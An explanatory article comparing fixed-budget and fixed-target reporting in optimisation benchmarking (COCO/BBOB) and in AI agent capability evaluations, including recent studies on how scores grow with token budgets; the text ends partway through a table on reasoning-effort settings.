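# Fixed-budget and fixed-target reporting of AI capability evaluations: what black-box optimisation benchmarking offers

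## What are fixed-budget and fixed-target comparisons?

Any test of a problem-solving system yields two quantities, the quality of the result and the amount of resources used to reach it. One way to compare systems is to "fix one and measure the other", as Nikolaus Hansen, who researches the testing of optimisation algorithms at the French institute Inria, put it on a lecture slide. A fixed-budget comparison gives every system the same budget, meaning the most that a run may use, and compares the results. A fixed-target comparison sets one result that every system must reach and compares how much each had used when it first reached it.

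Researchers who benchmark optimisation algorithms have developed methods for both kinds of comparison. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes fixed-budget reporting, which gives the score at a fixed expenditure, as typical for AI evaluations. It finds fixed-target reporting, which gives the expenditure at a fixed score, mostly in studies of how the cost of using models has fallen. METR also notes in a footnote that many of these metrics have counterparts in optimisation benchmarking.

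### Black-box optimisation

An optimisation algorithm looks for the input that makes some function as small as possible. In black-box optimisation, the algorithm has no formula for the function. It submits a point, gets back the function's value there, and uses the values collected so far to choose the next point. For example, an engineer looking for the wing shape with the least drag may have to run a slow simulation for every candidate shape.

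Each submitted point uses one function evaluation, and the number of evaluations serves as the measure of time. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, which presents the benchmarking platform of that name, prefer this count to seconds because it does not depend on the computer, the programming language or the programmer's skill. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Benchmarking in Optimization* that one algorithm may do far more internal work per evaluation than another, so algorithms with equal counts can take different amounts of time. They recommend reporting both the number of evaluations and the running time.

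The record of a run fits on one graph. The horizontal axis shows the evaluations spent and the vertical axis the best value found so far. Since the best value so far can only improve, the line descends in steps and never climbs. In symbols, if the algorithm has tried the points x₁, x₂, … , the height of the line after t evaluations is

m(t) = min { f(x₁), …, f(xₜ) }.

The fixed-budget result is m(b), the height at which a vertical line drawn at a budget b meets the curve. A horizontal line drawn at a target value τ meets the curve at the first t for which m(t) ≤ τ. That t is the runtime, which is measured in evaluations. Suppose a run's best value first falls to 10 at evaluation 730 and stands at 8 after 1,000 evaluations. Its result for a budget of 1,000 is 8, and its runtime for a target of 10 is 730. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) hold in *COCO: Performance Assessment* that these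 are essentially the only ways to measure performance from such a graph.

A single recorded run gives a result for every budget up to the point where it stopped, and a runtime for every target it reached.

Either line can fail to give a useful reading. If the budget is very generous, the algorithm may have solved the problem long before the vertical line, and the measurement understates how good it is. If the target is very hard, the curve may not reach the horizontal line before the run stops. The run is then censored, meaning that we know only that the runtime is longer than the run. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues consider this the main practical difference between the two approaches. Every real run has some limit, so a fixed-budget result always exists, whereas anyone who fixes a target must decide what to do with the runs that missed it. Hansen and colleagues accept this difficulty but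 still favour fixed targets, because runtimes support statements such as "seven times faster".

### COCO and BBOB

COCO (Comparing Continuous Optimizers) is free software that runs an algorithm on a suite of test problems, logs its progress and turns the logs into graphs and tables. Its standard suite is BBOB (black-box optimisation benchmarking), which grew out of a workshop series that began in 2009. COCO's public archive holds more than 250 data sets from algorithms run on this suite alone.

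BBOB consists of 24 functions in five groups. The simplest is the sphere function, the sum of the squared coordinates, whose graph in two dimensions is a smooth bowl. Others have many local valleys where a search can get stuck. Each function comes in several dimensions, meaning numbers of variables to adjust. The documentation in MetaBox's *COCO BBOB* lists 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Each function usually has 15 instances in each dimension, which are versions with the lowest point moved to a random place and given a different value. That makes 24 × 6 × 15 = 2,160 problems.

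Without instances, an algorithm that happened to try the origin first would solve the sphere function at once. Instances also replace repeated runs on the same problem. An algorithm runs once on each problem, and its 15 runs on a given function in a given dimension are treated as 15 repeated attempts.

*COCO: The Experimental Procedure* (Hansen, Tušar and colleagues, 2016) calls the suite's set-up "budget-free", meaning that experimenters may stop after a handful of evaluations or after many millions, but they can compare two algorithms only up to the smaller of the two budgets. The procedure does require an algorithm to use the same settings and stopping rules on every function. The algorithm may use the number of dimensions, the region to search and a starting point as input, but not which of the 24 functions it is working on.

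The designers set the lowest value of every function, so they can define targets by their distance from it. One COCO graph uses 51 targets, spaced from 100 above the lowest value down to a hundred-millionth above it.

### Testing a language model or an agent

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest capability evaluation, the model answers a question, and a program or a person checks the answer.

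An agent is a language model joined to a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, controls how much of the earlier work it can see and determines when the run ends. The model writes a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Each call to the model is a step (or turn), and a long task can take hundreds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together, so the same model in a different scaffold counts as a different system.

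Anthropic uses "task" to mean a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. One attempt at a task is a run (Anthropic prefers "trial"), and a collection of tasks is a suite. Many tasks end in a pass or fail. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used suite of programming tasks, the agent receives a reported fault in a real piece of software and passes if its repair makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. Evaluators repeat each task because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) made five runs per task under each test condition. These runs repeat an identical task, whereas COCO would use fresh instances.

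Without a limit, a stuck agent could go on indefinitely. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets evaluators cap a run's tokens, steps, messages, clock time or cost in dollars. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, when a run hits its cap, the software still scores whatever the agent has produced, "albeit nearly always as 'incorrect'".

A failed run can mean that the agent ran out of budget or that it gave up. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) documents both on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks. One anonymised model had exhausted its token limit in about 81% of its failed runs, while another typically called a tool for giving up long before the limit. A higher limit might have turned some of the first model's failures into successes, though the evaluators doubted it would have been many. It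 could hardly have helped in the runs that the second model chose to end early.

For a single pass/fail task, the graph of result against budget used jumps once from 0 to 1, or stays at 0 if the run never succeeds. A graph of the number of tasks solved across a whole suite is more informative. Higher is now better, so the curve rises where the optimiser's curve fell, but the fixed-budget and fixed-target cuts work as before.

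### Ten tasks and two agents

In an invented example, agents A and B each get one run at each of ten tasks, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run. The evaluators record how many tokens each successful run had used when it passed, so they can also count the tasks each agent solved within any smaller limit.

| Tokens allowed per task | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 3 |
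| 3 million | 5 | 5 |
| 10 million | 6 | 8 |

Each row is a vertical cut. A leads by two tasks at 1 million tokens, and B leads by two at 10 million. An evaluator who published only the first row would therefore rank A and B in the opposite order from one who published only the last, although neither would have made a measurement error.

A horizontal cut fixes a target, such as five tasks solved. A reaches this target with 1 million tokens per task, a third of the 3 million that B needs. If the target is eight tasks solved, B reaches it within 10 million tokens per task, but A has no runtime for it. From A's four unsuccessful runs, we can conclude at most that A would need more than 10 million tokens per task to solve eight, and possibly no allowance would be enough. The comparison therefore still depends on which target is chosen. The two curves cross, and any single cut, horizontal or vertical,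 falls on one side of the crossing. A curve over all budgets, such as the cumulative distribution of runtimes plotted by COCO, would show both sides.

The token figures are the maximum allowed per task, not the total used. With an allowance of 3 million tokens, B uses fewer on tasks it solves quickly and may use the full amount on tasks it fails.

The example also treats "five tasks" as a single target, but in a real evaluation A and B may solve different sets of five, and A's may be the easy ones. METR is wary of treating such results as equivalent, but considers it safe if every task is equally valuable or if all agents find the same tasks hard.

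The other assumption is that a run with a limit of 10 million tokens shows what would have happened with a limit of 1 million. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* simulates smaller limits this way, counting a success only if the tokens used fit within the smaller limit. METR adds that this is valid only if the run depends on its past and not on expectations about what is still to come. An agent that plans its work around a known token limit would violate this condition.

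### Where the two fields differ

BBOB's designers wrote their problems, so they know the best possible result on each, can produce a fresh instance whenever they want, and can make a function harder by adding dimensions. Evaluators of agents mostly collect their tasks from software projects, examinations and security contests, and learn how hard a task is by watching people or models attempt it. They cannot always be sure that a task is solvable. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is usually broken. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, another suite for agents, did not specify where the agent had to save its script, although the tests checked for it in a particular place. A missing runtime on BBOB reflects the algorithm and its budget, but on an agent's task it may reflect a badly written instruction.

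On BBOB, every evaluation counts the same, whichever algorithm makes it, whereas tokens differ in price. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts. It counts a token that the model writes as two tokens of fresh input, and an input token that the provider has already processed and stored as a tenth of a fresh one. It also stops every run after 10 hours, so a run may reach either its token limit or its time limit first. Other evaluators cap only steps or only clock time, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate token equivalents to put published limits on a common scale. They set their own limits according to the complexity of the task, from 5 million tokens for an examination question to 100 million for a simulated attack on a computer network.

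COCO's measures depend on purpose-built problems and a single unit of budget. How meaningful do they remain when task difficulty is uncertain, units differ in price and harder tasks need larger budgets?

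## Why do optimisation researchers prefer fixed targets, and are they right?

Hansen and colleagues first set out what a performance measure should do, then ask whether fixed budgets or fixed targets provide it. A measure should give a quantity rather than just a ranking. Its values should vary widely, because a measure on which most systems score between 0.98 and 1.0 hardly distinguishes them. It should also be interpretable, relevant outside the experiment, and as simple as possible. They argue that runtime meets all of these requirements, and that no other available measure has a generic, meaningful and quantitative interpretation. *Anytime Performance Assessment in Blackbox Optimization Benchmarking* repeated the claim almost word for word in 2022.

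### Seven times faster, or half the error

"Seven times faster" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which is a scale with a true zero. Weight in kilograms has a true zero, but temperature in degrees Celsius doesn't, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Runtime counted in evaluations has a true zero, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 evaluations is seven times faster than one that needs 7,000, whatever the problem. If each evaluation is a ten-minute simulation, the first algorithm finishes in about a week and the second in about seven.

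The fixed-budget counterpart would be "A's error is half of B's", where the error is the gap between the best value found and the lowest possible value. Error also has a true zero, so the ratio is mathematically valid. But nobody can say in advance how much harder it is to halve an error. According to Hansen and colleagues, this usually depends on the function, on how the experimenter defines quality, and even on which two values are being compared.

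An algorithm that reaches half the error of another could have a trivial advantage or an enormous one, because the difficulty of halving the error varies so much. On the sphere function, the points with an error of at most ε form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume in n dimensions is proportional to ε^(n/2). Pure random search lands in the ball with a probability proportional to that volume, and the expected number of attempts is one divided by the probability, so halving ε multiplies the expected runtime by 2^(n/2). That means twice as many evaluations in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 20. A good local search on the same function shrinks the error by a constant factor over a fixed number of evaluations, so each halving takes the same modest number of extra evaluations.

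This objection is weaker when the objective has a unit that the user cares about. An airline could use a wing with half the drag, however many evaluations the search took. Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, reports that after 15 minutes of designing a concrete shell, two solvers reached an objective value 48% lower than the best rival tool did. If the objective is a physical quantity such as weight or deflection, an engineer can use that figure directly. Many objectives are not physical quantities. Chekuri, Ramarao and Prashanth (2026), in *REMBGO for Evaluation-Limited Optimization*, tune the controller of a device that steadies the power supply of an electric arc furnace. Their objective is 60% of one disturbance measure plus 40% of another, plus penalties, so halving it does not correspond to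 halving any one quantity in the plant.

### What happens when the scale changes

The second argument for fixed targets is that an order-preserving change of the objective, such as replacing every value by its square root, doesn't affect how many evaluations some algorithms need to reach a target, provided the target is changed in the same way. Several families of algorithms, including evolution strategies, differential evolution and particle swarm optimisation, only check which of two points is better, so they visit the same points in the same order after the change. A target of 4 becomes a target of 2, and the algorithm reaches it at the same evaluation as before.

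With fixed-budget results, however, transforming the objective values can change which algorithm has the better average. Suppose lower values are better, and A's two runs end at 0 and 9 while B's both end at 4. B is ahead, with an average of 4 against A's 4.5. If we take square roots of the same results, A has 0 and 3, which average 1.5, and B has 2 and 2, which average 2, so A is ahead.

The example depends on averaging. In any pair of runs, the better result stays better under every order-preserving change, so comparing by ranks or medians mostly avoids the problem. Chekuri and colleagues take the median of 30 runs on each function before ranking their algorithms. Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska (2023), in *Particle Swarm Optimization or Differential Evolution*, average 51 runs before ranking, so their ranks can depend on the scale of the objective. However, ranks discard the size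 of the difference, and Hansen and colleagues asked first for a quantity.

### Runs that give no usable reading

Fixed-budget and fixed-target reporting both lose information on some runs, and they need different remedies. With a fixed budget, runs that solve the problem early either tie or differ in ways that may not reflect the quality of the algorithm. Hansen and colleagues warn against preferring an error of 10⁻³⁰ to one of 10⁻¹⁰, because the smaller error may only mean that the algorithm lacked a sensible stopping rule. They advise setting a final target and recording the runtime of any run that reaches it, which in effect means using fixed-target reporting for those runs.

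With a fixed target, the experimenter can continue a censored run, meaning one that stopped before reaching the target. If the run isn't continued, COCO can still count its evaluations through simulated restarts, drawing recorded runs at random until it draws a successful one and adding up the evaluations they used. If every run failed, there is no runtime to report.

Hansen and colleagues also mention comparing the final values of the runs that missed the target, but they add that this supports only a ranking and so defeats the original purpose. However, when the failed runs were equally long, this is a fixed-budget comparison, and it provides information where the fixed-target measure provides none.

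### The case for fixing the budget

Most published comparisons fix the budget. *How Does the Number of Objective Function Evaluations Impact Our Understanding* (Kazikova, Pluhacek and Senkerik, 2021) describes giving each method the same number of evaluations as standard practice for metaheuristics, the general-purpose search methods that make up much of this field. This gives every run a clear stopping point and is fairer than an equal number of iterations, because some methods evaluate many more points per iteration than others. The competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) set the example, with limits ranging from 50 evaluations per variable to 10 million in total.

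Convention is a weak argument, but some users do have a fixed budget. In the furnace application, one tuning run used 1,040 evaluations, each a detailed electrical simulation, and lasted 98 to 273 minutes depending on the controller and the computers. Someone in that position will stop at 1,040 evaluations and install the best controller found. They have no particular target value in mind, and it doesn't help them to know that a method would reach one after 50,000 evaluations. Ambrosini describes architects in much the same position, who can run about a thousand evaluations of a computationally demanding model.

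Theorists have also compared the two views. *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues, 2021), which studies what can be proved about the progress of evolutionary algorithms, recalls a result about artificial immune systems. These search methods typically take longer than evolutionary algorithms to find the optimum, but they provably find better solutions when the budget is small. The time to the optimum alone would not reveal this advantage, although the times to intermediate targets could.

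Buzdalov and colleagues tie the choice between fixed-budget and fixed-target results to the decision the results will inform. Suppose a user wants to start with one algorithm and later switch to another. Fixed-budget results show which algorithm to run first if the switch will happen after a certain number of evaluations, and fixed-target results show this if it will happen once the solution is good enough. The researchers still recommend concentrating on fixed targets, partly because more existing designs react to the quality of the solution than to elapsed time, and partly because fixed-budget theorems are harder to prove and not clearly more informative. The second reason matters a good deal to theorists but little to experimenters, who can read both results off the same graph.

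When evaluations are expensive, COCO still measures runtime, but its designers use budgets to set the targets instead of choosing error levels directly. They choose a few reference budgets, such as 0.5, 1.2, 3, 10 and 50 evaluations per variable. For each budget, they find the easiest target for which a reference algorithm's average runtime exceeds that budget. An algorithm that reaches the target within the budget has beaten the reference. Hansen and colleagues like this method because people find it easier to pick a sensible budget than a sensible error level. The drawback is that the targets depend on the choice of reference algorithm.

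### Rankings that change with the budget

The choice of budget matters because the order of algorithms can change with it, as several large studies have found. Piotrowski and colleagues look back at their 2017 comparison of 32 algorithms at different budgets, which included particle swarm methods and differential evolution. Particle swarm methods move a group of candidate points partly towards the best places found so far, while differential evolution builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. The particle swarms seemed inferior to differential evolution except at the lowest budgets, where they did better.

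Chekuri and colleagues ran an unusually fine-grained budget sweep, testing five optimisers on the 12 functions of the CEC 2022 suite at 14 budgets for each of two problem dimensionalities, with 50,400 runs in all. The table gives the mean rank in 10 dimensions at three of the budgets, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. PSO is a particle swarm, GWO is the grey wolf optimiser (another swarm method), FP-SHADE is a form of differential evolution, and REMBGO is the researchers' own refinement of an earlier method, EMBGO.

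| Optimiser | 200 evaluations | 1,040 evaluations | 200,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 1.92 | 2.75 | 2.54 |
| GWO | 1.92 | 2.83 | 4.92 |
| FP-SHADE | 4.08 | 4.00 | 1.63 |
| EMBGO | 4.42 | 3.17 | 2.63 |
| REMBGO | 2.67 | 2.25 | 3.29 |

GWO falls from joint first to last, and FP-SHADE rises from fourth to first. REMBGO ranks best in the middle column, but the differences among the five in that column are not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The comparison between REMBGO and its parent also reverses. With 200 evaluations, REMBGO is significantly better on ten of the 12 functions and worse on none, but with 200,000 it is better on none and worse on three. Testing the refinement only at the competition's budget would have suggested that it made the algorithm worse.

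Chekuri and colleagues ran every budget as a separate experiment because some of these methods plan their search around the total budget. They take large steps early and small ones towards the end, so a long run stopped at evaluation 1,040 differs from a run given a budget of 1,040. Ambrosini gives the example of L-SHADE, a well-known form of differential evolution that shrinks its pool of candidates as the budget runs down. Starting with 20 candidates and a budget of 1,200, it has dropped a quarter of them after 300 evaluations, when it has barely sampled a problem with 30 variables. Even with a fixed target, the runtime of such a method depends on the budget announced at the start.

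Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, covered far more algorithms. They ran 294 implementations on the 24 BBOB functions in four dimensions, about 1.4 million runs, and read off the results at seven budgets between 10 and 10,000 evaluations per variable. On two of the functions, one implementation of differential evolution led at low budgets but fell behind BIPOP-CMA-ES, a method that learns the shape of the landscape and restarts when it gets stuck, at higher ones. On the sphere and a simple slope, a large fraction of the 294 had solved the problem by the highest budget and so tied. These are the early finishers described above, and there are so many of them that the ranking on those functions gives almost no information.

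The pattern extends to problems with two goals. Oszczypała, Ibehej and Kůdela (2025), in *Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation*, compared 65 methods for deciding how many spare components to build into a repairable system, where more spares keep the system running but cost more. The methods that led under small search budgets differed from those that led under medium or large ones, and the researchers conclude that a single ranking at the final budget can mislead. A better way of choosing the starting solutions gave a substantial early advantage and could also change the ranking, so results at small budgets partly reflect how good the starting solutions are.

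Some reversals have causes other than the budget. In *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter* (2023), Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska tested 73 algorithms on four sets of competition problems. The algorithms that did best on the 2020 set were mostly moderate to poor on the older sets. The 2020 competition allows far more evaluations, but it also has fewer problems and different ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of the budget from that of the problems. Kazikova and colleagues changed only the budget. They gave seven algorithms 10,000 and then 70,000 evaluations per variable on the same functions, and found that the increase could change the outcome of the comparison. On one function with 100 variables, some algorithms made no visible progress for more than 700,000 evaluations and then began to improve again.

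Where curves cross, as those of agents A and B did, a single target is as arbitrary as a single budget, so not all of this is evidence for fixed targets. Fixed targets still have the advantage of a unit with a stable meaning, but guarding against an unlucky choice requires many targets or many budgets.

### Quality profiles

Fasano, Piermarini and Roma (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles*, propose the quality profile, a graph that fixes the budget and plots the share of problems solved against the level of precision. They describe this as "reversing the rationale behind data profiles", the standard graphs that fix the precision and plot the share of problems solved against the budget.

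Precision here is a fraction τ between 0 and 1. Let f_start be the value at the starting point, f_end the value that the algorithm reached, and f_ref a reference value, by default the best that any of the compared algorithms found. The height of the profile at τ is the share of problems for which

f_end − f_ref ≤ τ (f_start − f_ref).

At τ = 0.01, for example, a problem counts as solved if the algorithm has closed at least 99% of the gap between the starting value and the reference. At τ = 0, a problem counts only if the algorithm matched the best known result.

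Fasano and colleagues drew these graphs for seven algorithms on 145 problems, with budgets from 250 to 1,000 evaluations per variable. NEWUOA, which fits a simple curved surface to the points it has tried, reached high precision on more problems even at the smallest budget. Methods that search along a fixed pattern of directions made faster progress at first but struggled to reach higher precision. An average of final values would have hidden this contrast. The graphs also include problems on which the algorithms reached different solutions, although researchers usually exclude such problems when they compare speed.

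The objections to fixed budgets also apply to quality profiles, though less strongly. Multiplying the objective by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the profiles unchanged, but taking its square root changes them. If the start is 100, the reference 0 and the result 1, the problem counts as solved from τ = 0.01 upwards, but after taking square roots it counts only from τ = 0.1. The default reference value also depends on which algorithms are compared, so adding one strong algorithm can lower the curves of all the others. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this and note that choosing the reference independently of the compared algorithms avoids it. On BBOB, the known minimum of each function can serve as that reference.

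### Does the argument apply to AI scores?

A typical AI evaluation reports the share of tasks solved within a budget, which is more like a single point on one of these profiles than an optimiser's final error. The share is on a ratio scale, since 0% means no tasks solved and 40% means twice as many as 20%. If the suite is a fair sample of the work a company wants done, an agent scoring 40% would complete about twice as many of its jobs as one scoring 20%. A user can act on that number, so the complaint that fixed-budget results lack meaning does not apply to this measure.

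The invariance argument is also much weaker when an agent can only pass or fail a task, because there are no intermediate values to rescale. It applies again when evaluators give partial credit. An evaluator who gives three points out of ten for a half-finished repair has chosen a scale, and another reasonable choice could reverse the order of two averages, just as the square root did.

An agent that solves twice the share of tasks is not necessarily twice as capable. Suppose X solves 20 tasks out of 100 and Y solves 40. The evaluator then adds 100 easy tasks that both agents solve. The scores become 60% and 70%, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to about 1.17, although neither agent has changed. Near the top of the scale, the ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Going from 98% to 99% raises the number of successes by about 1% but halves the number of failures,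 which matters to someone who has to find and repair every failure. Hansen and colleagues wanted to avoid this crowding near the top, and they mention a logarithm of one minus the score as a possible remedy, provided that it magnifies differences that matter.

Runtimes are easier to interpret, but only on a single task. If two agents repair the same fault and one spends a seventh of the money, "seven times cheaper" can be taken literally. Across a suite, the target is usually itself a share of tasks, such as 50% solved, and depends on the mix in the same way. Before the evaluator added the easy tasks, neither X nor Y could reach 50%. Afterwards both could, and the comparison mostly measured how cheaply they solved the easy tasks.

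AI evaluations have a counterpart to the optimiser's halved error. An evaluator who tested at only one budget and kept only the final scores cannot tell from scores of 20% and 40% how much harder the additional tasks were. They might have needed slightly more tokens than the rest or a hundred times more.

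## How much do AI results change with the budget?

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, published the broadest study of this question in June 2026. It covers seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with budget limits far above those that most evaluators use. In the main experiment, they tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT on five benchmarks. For the other two benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, they reused results that AISI had already collected from ten models on one and five on the other.

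All six models in the main experiment used the same scaffold, which made it easy for them to keep working. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced older parts with a summary, so the run could continue beyond the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right.

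The study's success curves show the share of runs that had succeeded within a given number of tokens. A run on a pass/fail task counted as a success from its first correct answer onwards, so the curves never fall, even if the model later replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues needed to know the token budget at which evaluators usually stop in order to measure what they miss. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit, so some of the usual budgets below are estimates.

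FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert-level questions from many disciplines. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro of tasks that require changes to real software. In HealthBench, answers to medical questions are graded against criteria written by physicians. The study reports the total gains, averaged over the six models. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

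| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

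TerminalBench's total gain is almost as small as HealthBench's, but the study raised TerminalBench's budget by only 37% and HealthBench's by a factor of more than 600. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gains the second most and HealthBench the least. TerminalBench's figure of 9.2 is rough, because it is extrapolated from the 37% increase. The budget increases for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam are also somewhat overstated, because their published limits count only the tokens a model writes, while the study's limits also count those it reads.

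The averages hide large differences. McFadyen and colleagues report a gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath, which is between one and two tasks in a sample of 12. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not.

### Why AISI's blog post has larger figures

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Differences in starting budget explain why the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are so much smaller.

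The paper's measurements start at the top of the usual budget range. TerminalBench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the task, with a median of 15 minutes, and the 3.3-hour limit corresponds to 7.3 million tokens. Published limits for SWE-Bench Pro run from 50 to 250 turns, or from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens. Most of the improvement in score comes before the paper's starting point, so an evaluator who stops at 50 turns misses far more than 0.3 points.

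On Humanity's Last Exam, AISI's blog post reports an improvement of about 22% between 1 million and 5 million tokens, whereas the paper reports 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million. The different starting budgets cannot explain this, because a curve that never falls cannot gain more over part of a range than over the whole of it. The blog post's percentages are therefore probably proportional increases, not points. The six models averaged about 42% at the full budget, so a proportional increase of 22% would mean they scored about 34% at 1 million tokens and gained 8 points, which fits within the paper's 11.9. Read the same way, the 25% on software tasks would be a gain of about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%.

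### Which curves were still rising?

McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has flattened by its slope over the last doubling of the budget. If y(b) is the score at budget b, the slope is

g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in points per tenfold increase, and a curve counts as flat if g is below 1. Since a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, this means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

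By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on AISI's 71 cyber tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

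Under this rule, one or two late successes can be enough for a curve to count as rising. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is 1.5 successes, so it takes two. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model and condition, it takes one. Luck could easily explain the mixed results on SWE-Bench Pro, but it is unlikely to explain the same result for all ten models on the cyber tasks.

A curve may also flatten because runs stopped before using their full budget. An automatic check ended a run when the model had submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. This check ended at least 92% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, so a higher token limit alone would have changed almost nothing. On TerminalBench, 39% of the failed runs with feedback had used all 10 million tokens. The HealthBench curve was flat only for single long runs. Spreading the same tokens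 over ten separate runs greatly increased the share of tasks with at least one good answer.

AISI has tested its largest budgets in cybersecurity. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint test with the security company Irregular, in which AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI warns that the result may not carry over to other fields, and cites METR's finding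 that some software tasks do not show the same continued gains.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two long simulated scenarios. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, without a plateau. On the longer, 32-step scenario, newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models plateaued on this scenario. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high score.

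### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher at the same budget because it solves tasks that older models could not, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens and so finishes more of them within the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three effects separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeeded. They measured efficiency by the median number of output tokens in successful runs.

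They then fitted each quantity to the models' release dates and task difficulty. The table converts their coefficients into the fitted difference between the oldest and the newest model on tasks of average difficulty. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task, newest as a share of oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
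| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | – |
| AISI cyber tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | 25% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | – |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | – | 51% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | 81% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Those gains do appear more consistently than savings in tokens, but the savings are substantial where they exist. The newest model needed a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the cyber tasks and half as many on HealthBench.

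Efficiency is the only one of the three that fixes a target (solving a given task) and compares runtimes. It is also the hardest to compare fairly, because each model's figure covers only the tasks it solved, and newer models solve more of the long ones. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the tasks that every model had solved. The savings remained on the same four benchmarks, but on the cyber tasks the newest model needed 40% of the oldest model's tokens, compared with 25% in the first analysis.

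Newer models tended to pass a 5% success rate at a smaller budget than older ones. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, their success rates also rose faster with budget after that point. In those cases, the newer model is usually ahead at every budget, and its lead grows with the budget. A test with a low budget limit therefore ranks the generations correctly but understates the gap between them. However, AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

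### Low, medium and high effort

Many developers offer a setting for reasoning effort, which influences how much a model writes before it answers or acts. The setting changes how much compute a run uses, but it is not a strict budget because it doesn't stop the run at a given amount. Many evaluators now report scores at several settings.

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried three settings with two models on 161 practical tasks, such as scheduling and coordinating work across several online services. Each model attempted each task three times, and the score is the share of tasks it passed all three times.

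| Setting | GPT-5.4: score | GPT-5.4: output tokens per run | Gemini 3.1 Pro: score | Gemini 3.1 Pro: output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 2,381 | 32.3% | 1,659 |
| Medium | 61.5% | 3,631 | 34.2% | 2,014 |
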